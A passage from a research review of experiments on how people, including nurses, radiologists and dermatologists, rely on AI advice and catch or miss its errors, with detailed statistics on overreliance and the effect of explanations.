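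When people saw the model's wrong verdicts, accuracy on those cases fell to 34 percent among tutors and about 25 percent among laypeople. Chen and colleagues count every mistake on these cases as overreliance, which gives rates of 66 and 76 percent. But without AI, people got 52 to 54 percent of these cases wrong, so the wrong verdicts raised error rates by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for laypeople.

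The tutors rejected more of the wrong verdicts than the laypeople did, but they also rejected more of the correct ones. Averaged over all versions of the task, the tutors were right 71 percent of the time and the laypeople 75 percent. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

Liu found a similar trade-off among non-experts in a task about art. Some people were simply more willing than others to follow the AI, and those who did better when it was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct (a correlation of −0.42). Their relative AI reliance (RAIR) averaged 31 percent and their relative self-reliance (RSR) 67 percent, which gives a checking ability of about −0.03, or almost none.

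### Errors on cases that people find easy

An experiment with nurses shows that people may fail to object to an AI even when a case is easy for them and hard only for the AI. In such cases they should know enough to object.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their *npj Digital Medicine* study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They did better if they rated patients who were heading for an emergency higher than the rest. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both.

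Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. The AI performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily by themselves, but when those cases came with misleading predictions, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

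Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell whether a prediction was right or wrong, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patients, so someone who can judge a case well alone may judge it differently when shown a risk score. The researchers don't think that participants were lazy or had consciously handed the decision to the AI.

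The large percentages describe the most misleading predictions, not a typical shift on a ward, and they don't show how many correct judgments people abandoned. Nearly all the participants were students, so experienced nurses might be better at resisting misleading predictions. But the biography experiment supports the same conclusion on a much simpler task. Without the AI's prediction, participants almost never made its mistakes on the easy biographies, whereas 21 percent agreed with those mistakes when they saw the prediction. They saw it before forming their own view, which may have made it harder to ignore.

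The nursing experiment also weakens the idea that people check worst where they are least competent. People can miss errors on hard cases because they don't know enough to see them, but they can also miss errors on easy cases because the AI's advice keeps them from using what they know. Asking people to write down their own answer first might help with easy cases, but it would help much less with hard ones, where their own answer is often wrong.

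### Showing people more of the AI's reasoning

Designers often try to make AI errors easier to catch by showing how the system reached its answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this by asking 240 laypeople with experience buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether cars' asking prices were reasonable. A language model assessed each price from the photographs, from the technical specifications and from both together. Its combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time.

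Participants who saw only the combined verdict followed it in 67.8 percent of the cases where it was right and overrode it in 43.8 percent of those where it was wrong. Participants who also saw the separate verdicts, with a written explanation for each, followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 percent).

People with the plainest display therefore followed correct advice 11.6 percentage points more often than wrong advice. For people with the richest display, the difference was 12.8 points. The extra information made the AI more persuasive but barely improved people's ability to tell when it was wrong. Their decisions still became more accurate, because the AI was usually right. Nobody judged the cars without AI, so the experiment can't show how much the advice itself helped.

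Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, people followed right advice more often, with the rate rising from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but overrode wrong advice less often, with the rate falling from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement gave people no reason to trust the AI more. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

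When the separate verdicts conflicted, people overrode wrong advice about as often without seeing the conflict (46.2 percent of cases) as after seeing it (46.7 percent). The display did not explain what a conflict meant, and a buyer who saw that the photographs and specifications led to different verdicts still had to work out which to believe.

Bansal and colleagues tried to give people a more useful warning on the beer and book reviews. When the AI's confidence was low, their program highlighted evidence for both the AI's answer and the opposite one. These low-confidence cases included seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews. People agreed with the AI less often on them, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The researchers note that people who doubt the AI must still be able to solve the problem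 themselves. People must also notice the mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence, because the program gives no warning about those.

### What people learn from the errors they see

Seeing an AI make mistakes can affect how much people use it later. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people thought an AI was less accurate if it failed on easy tasks than if it failed on hard ones. This inference seems reasonable for a person, since someone who fails at simple arithmetic will probably fail at calculus, but AI systems can fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on ones that they find hard.

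Anthis and colleagues tested whether such errors also change people's willingness to use an AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success.

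The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. The estimate is imprecise, so errors on easy diagrams could still lower bids more than errors on hard ones, by about as much as two more errors would. The tasks also differed only in the number and arrangement of boxes, and were simple enough for participants to recognize every failure.

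In ordinary work, people learn only from the errors they discover. If they discover errors mostly on easy cases, they can learn an AI's weaknesses there but still overestimate it on hard ones. They would need later feedback to correct that impression, such as a biopsy result for a spot that both the doctor and the AI had called benign.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn about the AI from feedback, which is accurate when they verify and otherwise makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. Overreliance rises steeply with difficulty, but this isn't evidence about real people, because Biswas assumes from the start that the simulated people detect fewer wrong answers on harder tasks.

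The simulation is more useful for exploring how habits might spread. When simulated people became more inclined to accept AI answers unchecked after seeing others do so, overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 on a scale that weights errors by their severity. Letting them see when others checked their answers reversed the effect.

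## What do reader studies in radiology show?

Radiologists interpret medical images for a living, so they should be better than most people at using AI advice and at catching its errors. Researchers test this in reader studies by having radiologists judge a fixed set of images with and without AI, then comparing their answers with a reference standard.

### An accurate AI that did not help on average

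In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), or both. For each possible finding, they gave the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air seems to fill part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

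The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which works from the image alone. Many of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each one and treated a finding as present if the average was above 50 percent. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those five experts.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions closed about 18 percent of the usual gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's, but on average did not make them more accurate. Having the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, but made no measurable difference to how much the AI helped.

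The average combines gains on some X-rays with losses on others. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate where they had been unsure without AI, and less accurate where they had been confident that a finding was absent. Radiologists also became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Too few X-rays had very high predicted probabilities to measure their effect.

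This supports the idea that advice helps most where people are unsure, though some of the contrast may be regression to the mean. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the X-rays by the same unaided answers they used as the baseline, and confident right answers left little room for improvement. The pattern across levels of AI confidence is more trustworthy because CheXpert's prediction for a given X-ray never changes.

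### Why a correct prediction can mislead

Extra information should not make an ideal decision-maker worse on average, because she can disregard whatever is useless. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view. Their model uses odds, so that a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(unaided odds)

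The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the AI gives that prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. For an ideal radiologist, b and d both equal 1. She also works out the strength of the evidence in light of what she has already seen, since she and the AI are looking at the same X-ray.

The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. If this is a radiologist's only mistake, she adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. She wastes some of the AI's information, but an ideal radiologist would also have changed any decision she changes.

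The other mistake, double-counting evidence, is more damaging. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading. An invented example shows how this can make useful information harmful. Suppose 10 percent of X-rays show a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60 percent, and then the AI gives 30 percent. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is evidence for the finding, because 30 percent is well above 10 percent, and it multiplies the odds by nearly four. If she treats it as independent evidence, her estimate rises from 60 to 85 percent.

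But suppose the AI usually gives about 70 percent for X-rays with a shadow like this one. Then 30 percent is evidence that the shadow is less worrying than it looks, and she should lower her estimate. She would have been better off without the prediction, even if it is accurate in the sense that 30 percent of all X-rays with that score have the finding.

In this example, underweighting the AI limits the harm. With b = 0.26 and full weight on her own view, she would rise only to 68 percent. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them what it adds to their own reading could therefore make them worse at interpreting such X-rays.

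In 22.5 percent of the unaided assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment would point radiologists in the wrong direction, and their average error rose by about 4 points on a 100-point probability scale when they saw the prediction. In another 52.4 percent, it would point them in the right direction but make the evidence look stronger than it was, and the error rose by about 3 points. In the remaining 25.1 percent, the error fell by 9.5 points. Weighted by how often they occurred, these changes almost exactly cancel out.

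The model reproduces the direction of these effects but understates their size. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists raise their estimates to be safe and never lower them, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. That can't explain why radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, because they improved by lowering their estimates.

To use such a prediction well, a radiologist needs to know how accurate the AI is and whether its prediction draws on evidence she missed or only on what she has already seen. She can't tell which from a probability alone. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggested training people to reason about overlapping evidence, or training AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using. The second approach would make the AI somewhat less accurate on its own, but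 its advice would be easier to combine with a human reading.

### Do weaker radiologists gain more?

About 48 percent of the radiologists did better with CheXpert than without it. In Yu and colleagues' reanalysis of this experiment, neither unaided accuracy nor experience reliably predicted who would benefit. If advice helped most where people would otherwise err, we would expect the less accurate or less experienced radiologists to benefit most.

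Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which having a realistic idea of their own accuracy was a better predictor of how much radiologists gained from AI. This makes sense if the main skill is knowing when to defer. A weak radiologist who thinks she is strong will reject good advice. Even a strong radiologist can benefit if she recognizes her few doubtful cases and uses the AI on those.

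### When the AI is wrong

CheXpert gave probabilities, so radiologists had no simple right or wrong answer to accept or reject. Other researchers have shown radiologists AI answers that were definitely wrong, some of them real AI errors and some made up by the researchers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

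When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups chose the right category 80 to 82 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent for moderately experienced ones and 46 percent for the most experienced.

The inexperienced group's results are about what one would expect if they accepted four in five suggestions without checking any. Radiologists who did this would be right on 80 percent of mammograms with correct suggestions and on at most 20 percent of those with wrong ones. The most experienced radiologists clearly did some checking, since they accepted at most 54 percent of the wrong suggestions. The figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how many of the mistakes people would have made without the advice.

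Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct and who received it, but not how hard the mammograms were. The same image is presumably harder for a beginner, so the results fit the idea that people are worst at checking advice on cases they find hard. Beginners may also defer more because they have less confidence or standing, however hard the image is.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found that real AI errors had a similar effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without version 4 of mdbrain, a commercial AI that marks suspicious places. Half of the scans had at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel.

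Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the places the AI had falsely marked. When they saw the false marks, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from 9. The most experienced readers were certain 19 times both with and without the marks. But the AI also helped the least experienced readers most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 percent.

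Most of the ratings that rose were for places that the same reader had confidently called clear without AI. Similarly, misleading predictions led the nurses described earlier to misjudge patients they could judge well alone. But the researchers didn't vary difficulty here either, and they included no scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm.

### A rough comparison of easy and hard images

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to decide from chest X-rays whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers planted errors in the supposed AI's results for two sets of X-rays, which happened to differ greatly in difficulty. On four X-rays that showed lung cancer, the supposed AI labeled the patient normal. Without AI, the radiologists had missed these cancers 2.7 percent of the time.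 On eight X-rays of healthy patients, it labeled the patient abnormal, a mistake the radiologists had made 51.4 percent of the time without AI.

The researchers showed radiologists the wrong AI results in three ways, varying whether a box outlined suspicious areas and whether the radiologists thought the hospital would keep the AI's result on file. Error rates rose to 21–33 percent on the easy X-rays and 80–86 percent on the hard ones.

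Two more experiments involved cancers that an AI had missed on mammograms. Bernstein and colleagues cite one by Alberdi and colleagues, who used an older computer-aided detection system. Sánchez describes the other, in which researchers tracked the eye movements of ten British screening readers. The table compares all of these results. Its last column shows accuracy with the wrong AI output divided by accuracy without AI, a rough estimate of relative self-reliance (RSR).

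| Experiment and type of AI error | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI output | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, missed cancers | 97% | 67–79% | 69–82% |
| Eye-tracking experiment, missed cancers | 71% | 39% | 55% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms | 49% | 14–20% | 29–40% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, missed cancers | 46% | 21% | 46% |

Wrong AI output lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points in every row, but people kept a smaller share of their right answers on the harder images. Laypeople showed much the same pattern when they sorted biographies by profession. The evidence is thin, because Bernstein and colleagues analyzed only five radiologists and their easy and hard images also involved different kinds of error. Radiologists may feel much safer ordering an unnecessary CT scan than ignoring a warning of cancer.

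Radiologists may also follow a false alarm they don't believe. In the aneurysm experiment, two radiologists said they would feel they had to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. Bernstein and colleagues found slightly fewer false alarms when radiologists thought the hospital would delete the AI's verdict (80.5 percent) than when they thought the hospital would keep it (86.0 percent). Radiologists who seem not to have checked the AI are therefore sometimes following it to avoid blame.

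### Finding small strokes and rejecting false alarms

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*. Diffusion-weighted imaging is a kind of MRI that shows brain tissue damaged by a recent stroke. The researchers chose 130 scans with strokes that were hard to see because they were very small, or small and only a few hours old. They added 40 scans with larger strokes and 80 from patients whose symptoms had passed and whose scans showed no stroke.

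Five readers, four of them trainees, judged every scan with and without JLK-DWI, a commercial AI that outlines suspected damage, at least four weeks apart. They found 90.6 percent of the strokes with the AI and 74.6 percent without it. Everyone had found all the larger strokes without help, so the whole improvement came from the hard scans, where the share of strokes found rose from about 67 to 88 percent.

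The AI achieved this by marking a lot. By itself, it found 94 percent of the strokes, but it also marked something on half of the scans without a stroke. If the readers had accepted all its marks, they would have correctly cleared only 50 percent of the patients without a stroke. They actually cleared 84.0 percent with the AI, compared with 88.8 percent without it.

The readers missed 25.4 percent of the strokes without AI and 9.4 percent with it, so on balance the AI led them to about 63 percent of the strokes they would have missed. Its false marks led them to raise a false alarm about 15 percent of the time. The difference of 48 points is a rough estimate of their ability to check the AI, and it is far above the near-zero results from laypeople judging hotel reviews or art.

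This experiment only partly shows that people can reject AI errors on hard cases. Jeong and colleagues selected the strokes for difficulty but not the scans without strokes, most of which the readers had judged correctly without AI. The strokes were hard for people but mostly easy for the AI, while the scans without strokes were easy for people but often hard for the AI. Such a mix is ideal for combining human and AI judgment. Still, readers did not know which kind of scan they were looking at, and had to decide whether each small mark was a stroke or an artifact.

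The readers were more likely to be misled by a false mark when it resembled a real stroke. Artifacts where the brain meets the skull or air produced about 40 percent of the AI's false marks but rarely misled a reader. Naturally bright tissue in the internal capsule, a common site of small strokes, produced 22 percent of the false marks but 37 percent of those that misled a reader. The ability to reject a false alarm seems to depend on how hard it is to tell from the real thing, and an average over all false alarms can hide this.

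Sánchez suggests that people can use this sort of AI well because it points to a place, which a clinician can inspect with little effort. That is plausible for a stroke that becomes obvious once someone points to it. It also explains why marks might be easier to check than a suggested BI-RADS category, which a radiologist can hardly judge without rating the image again. However, no experiment described here compared marks with suggested categories on the same images.

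Expertise may help as well. The one neuroradiologist in the stroke experiment gained most, finding 63 percent of strokes without the AI and 95 percent with it, with hardly any more false alarms. One of the neurology trainees correctly cleared 72.5 percent of the stroke-free patients without the AI but only 58.8 percent with it. With one reader of each kind, this difference could easily be chance. The readers also had no clinical information, and one of the researchers works for the AI's maker.

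### Little benefit on prostate scans

*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from Siemens's commercial Prostate AI (version VB50). Six radiologists, from trainees to experts, read the scans of 100 consecutive patients, 26 of whom had clinically significant cancer. They found 87 percent of these cancers with the AI and 89 percent without it, and correctly cleared 73 percent of the other patients either way.

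Readers changed their score for how suspicious a scan looked only 35 times in 600 readings, and trainees made 19 of those changes. Ponsiglione and colleagues report whether the patient had serious cancer for 23 of the changes. Of the 15 scores that readers lowered, 5 belonged to patients with serious cancer. Of the 8 that they raised, only 1 did. In total, 11 changes were in the right direction and 12 were in the wrong one, which is no better than chance.

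Several differences from the stroke experiment could explain this. The radiologists worked at a specialized center and knew each patient's age and blood-test results, so they may have needed less help. Nobody had selected the scans for difficulty. The radiologists also saw the AI's output immediately after giving their own answer, which may have made them reluctant to revise it. Ponsiglione and colleagues note that less experienced radiologists benefited in an earlier experiment with the same company's software, in which readers waited between sessions.

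The prostate results are therefore weak evidence that AI advice is useless on such scans, but they do suggest that an AI which helps on selected hard cases may do little for ordinary patients whose doctors already know a lot about them.

### Do written explanations help radiologists check?

A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis, which might help a radiologist spot a mistake. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and one or more images. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

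Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad.

Their figures give little support to that explanation. When the diagnosis and the reasons for it were both wrong, 30.4 percent of the radiologists' answers matched the AI's with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the plain diagnosis. When both were right, 90.8 and 90.1 percent matched. The radiologists therefore distinguished right from wrong advice about equally well in both groups. Some of the advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75 percent when it gave a plain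 diagnosis. On cases where the advice was equally correct in all three forms, the researchers found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning.

The list of five diagnoses seemed to make checking worse. Radiologists adopted its top suggestion 80 percent of the time when both the suggestion and the reasons were wrong. But each form of advice was wrong on only a few cases, and not always the same ones, so the lists' errors may have been more convincing. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning tended to do best on both the easier and the harder half of the cases, which doesn't suggest that explanations help only when people already know the answer.

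### From test sets to clinics

Researchers usually include a much higher proportion of diseased cases in a reader study than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need thousands of images to include a few dozen cancers. This changes how radiologists behave. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening program, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had found 61 percent of these cancers and cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. In the experiment, without AI, radiologists found 81 percent of the cancers but cleared only 67 percent of the healthy women.

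The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became quicker to suspect one. But the high share of cancers may not explain the whole change, because these radiologists were not the original readers and had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

The readers then reread the mammograms with Lunit's Insight MMG, an AI that the researchers had set to raise alarms about as often as a radiologist does in ordinary screening. This time they found 75 percent of the cancers and cleared 86 percent of the healthy women. The AI seemed to make readers miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, but largely because it moved unusually suspicious readers back toward their normal habits. In a real screening program, the same AI might have the opposite effect.

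Radiologists changed their minds mostly when they were unsure. After seeing the AI's output, they withdrew 30 to 48 percent of their alarms on mammograms they had rated mildly suspicious, and at most 10 percent of their alarms on those they had rated more suspicious. Of the alarms withdrawn in the mildly suspicious group, 61 to 70 percent were false, and the rest had correctly flagged cancers.

A high share of patients with disease in a study also makes an AI's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2 percent of patients have an aneurysm, an AI with typical accuracy will be wrong about eight of every nine patients it flags. Radiologists would then spend most of their checking effort on false alarms, and might learn to dismiss the AI's alarms too readily.

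The trade-off in the stroke experiment would change in the same way. On the test set, an average reader using the AI found about 27 more strokes and raised 4 more false alarms. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had a stroke and the rates stayed the same, a reader would find 16 more strokes and raise 43 more false alarms. Most strokes are also easier to see than those selected for the test set. In the hospital's original radiology reports, doctors with access to clinical information had identified 98.4 percent of the strokes among nearly 4,000 patients. The AI marked 43 of the 54 they missed, so accepting all 43 marks would have raised the figure to only 99.7 percent.

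Trials in ordinary screening avoid these distortions. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it, and cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

The completed trial also covered interval cancers, which are found between screenings. These are some of the hardest cases because screening often missed them or could not yet have shown them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI support, fewer were invasive (75 against 89) or at a more advanced stage by size (38 against 48). These results are reassuring about the overall effect on easily missed cancers, but the trial grouped the cancers by their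 biology, not by how hard they were to see. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, so the trial tested a new way of organizing screening rather than how well radiologists notice AI errors.

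## What do reader studies in dermatology show?

Researchers can often check skin cancer diagnoses against biopsy results, which are a firmer reference standard than they have for chest X-rays, especially in the hardest cases.

### How much could AI add when a dermatologist is unsure?

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) compared dermatologists with an AI on real patients at eight German university hospitals. The doctors, some of whom may still have been in training, examined 1,910 suspected melanomas, recorded a diagnosis for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They photographed each spot through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying glass, and then removed the spot so that a pathologist could make the final diagnosis.

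The researchers ran the photographs through ADAE, an open-source program that won a melanoma-recognition contest in 2020. They used one hospital's patients to set the program's threshold for flagging a spot, which left 1,571 spots for the comparison, including 653 melanomas. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas recognized and the share of other spots cleared. Guessing would score about 0.5.

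| Dermatologist's confidence | Spots | Dermatologists | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36 | 0.508 | 0.754 | +0.246 |
| 2 | 111 | 0.588 | 0.761 | +0.173 |
| 3 | 424 | 0.662 | 0.767 | +0.105 |
| 4 | 575 | 0.806 | 0.811 | +0.005 |
| 5 (highest) | 425 | 0.899 | 0.820 | −0.079 |

When the dermatologists were least confident, they did about as well as guessing, while the AI did only slightly worse than on the spots the dermatologists found easy. The figures for the lowest confidence level are imprecise because they come from 36 spots, but the AI also had a clear advantage on the 535 spots at levels 2 and 3.

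These differences are the potential gains from replacing all diagnoses by dermatologists at a given level with the AI's diagnoses. The researchers did not test how seeing the AI's answer would affect a dermatologist's decision.

The dermatologists' advantage at the highest confidence level also depends on how the researchers set the AI. They set it to miss few melanomas, even if that meant more false alarms. On the spots where the dermatologists were most confident, the AI cleared only 70 percent of the non-melanomas, while the dermatologists cleared 92 percent. But the AI missed about 15 of the 259 melanomas and the dermatologists missed about 32, so even very confident specialists could have benefited from some help. The study included only suspicious spots, so it also can't show how many melanomas doctors missed among spots that never worried them.

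Heinlein and colleagues suggest that dermatologists and AI could do better together, since at least one of them recognized 623 of the 653 melanomas. However, that figure does not count false alarms. The study's totals imply that if a clinic had classified a spot as melanoma whenever either the dermatologist or the AI did, it would have cleared only 59 percent of the spots that were not melanoma. Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.774, lower than the dermatologists alone (0.781) or the AI alone (0.798).

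To do better than that, someone has to judge whether the AI or the dermatologist is right when they disagree. The totals imply 453 disagreements, with the AI right in 217 and the dermatologist right in 236. A person who could not tell these two groups of cases apart would gain nothing by switching from one answer to the other.

### Laypeople who saw the AI's reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people use AI advice. Their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. For each person, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

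Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. Overall, accuracy rose from 69.7 percent without AI to 75.8 percent with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

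| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People who saw written explanations gained the most when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. They still did best overall, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would still be better than the verdict alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time.

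Wrong advice seems to do more harm than right advice does good, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But part of this imbalance arises because people's initial answers were right much more often than wrong, which left more room for harm than for improvement.

The following estimates assume that people would have been right on 70 percent of the photographs without AI, whether or not the AI was right about them. People who saw written explanations corrected about 44 percent of their mistakes when the AI was right, and gave up about 30 percent of their right answers when it was wrong. Their checking ability was therefore about 0.14, compared with 0.07 for people who saw only the verdict. Both figures are low, and they would be lower if the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for people.

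A written explanation can mislead people even when they can check what it describes. In one example, the AI misclassified an irregular but benign mole as a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson could see it in the photograph. But benign moles can be asymmetrical too, so seeing the asymmetry did not confirm the diagnosis.

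The quality of the written explanations also seemed to matter little. When the AI was right, people did better with these explanations than with heat maps or similar photographs, and this advantage was clearest for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

### Did primary care doctors catch the AI's errors?

In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in each of 12 photographs. They could list up to three diagnoses, the most likely first. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a temporary rash called pityriasis rosea or a skin lymphoma, and the rest showed other common conditions.

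Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 points to about 33 percent. The doctors gained most from the plain verdict (about 26 points) and least from written explanations (about 18), although the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on about 79 percent of them. In their own tests, it had averaged only about 48 percent across the four main diseases. If the AI had been right about 48 percent of the time in the experiment, and the doctors had responded to it in the same way, they would have gained about 13 points.

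When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any kind of explanation. They had so few right answers to begin with that wrong advice couldn't have lowered their accuracy much. The small change therefore doesn't establish that medical expertise acted as a "cognitive firewall", as Xu and colleagues argue, or that clinicians "caught AI errors", as Zewe reports.

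Under the same assumption, wrong advice made laypeople give up 21 to 30 percent of their right answers, depending on the explanation. If the doctors had been as easy to mislead, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2.4 to 3.5 points.

The experiment was also too small to detect such a drop reliably. The 153 doctors saw wrong advice about 380 times. If their unaided accuracy on those photographs was average, the advice could have turned only about 44 right answers into wrong ones, or 11 for each kind of explanation.

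Accuracy also doesn't show whether a doctor replaced one wrong answer with another. Suppose she thinks a rash is eczema, the AI's diagnosis is pityriasis rosea, and it is really a lymphoma. If she accepts the AI's answer, she has failed to catch its error, but her score stays the same. A better test would compare how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses with how often they adopted its right ones.

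The doctors also left much of the correct advice unused. Their overall gain implies that when their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they made the AI's their first choice only about 30 percent of the time. People who leave most correct advice unused will probably leave much wrong advice unused too, even if they can't tell the two apart. The share of cases where any of their three diagnoses was right rose much more, from 16.1 to about 60 percent, so many doctors probably added the AI's diagnosis below their own.

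Some evidence suggests that expertise helped. The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the research from the lead author's department, presents this as a sign that resilience grows with clinical experience. But the students relied on the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so they may have been more willing to follow advice rather than worse at judging it.

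The doctors' confidence is better evidence. Without AI, it was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the explanations improved the match between confidence and accuracy even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist, even if she can't correct the diagnoses herself.

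### Specialists with more right answers to lose

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 spots were benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on five randomly chosen spots.

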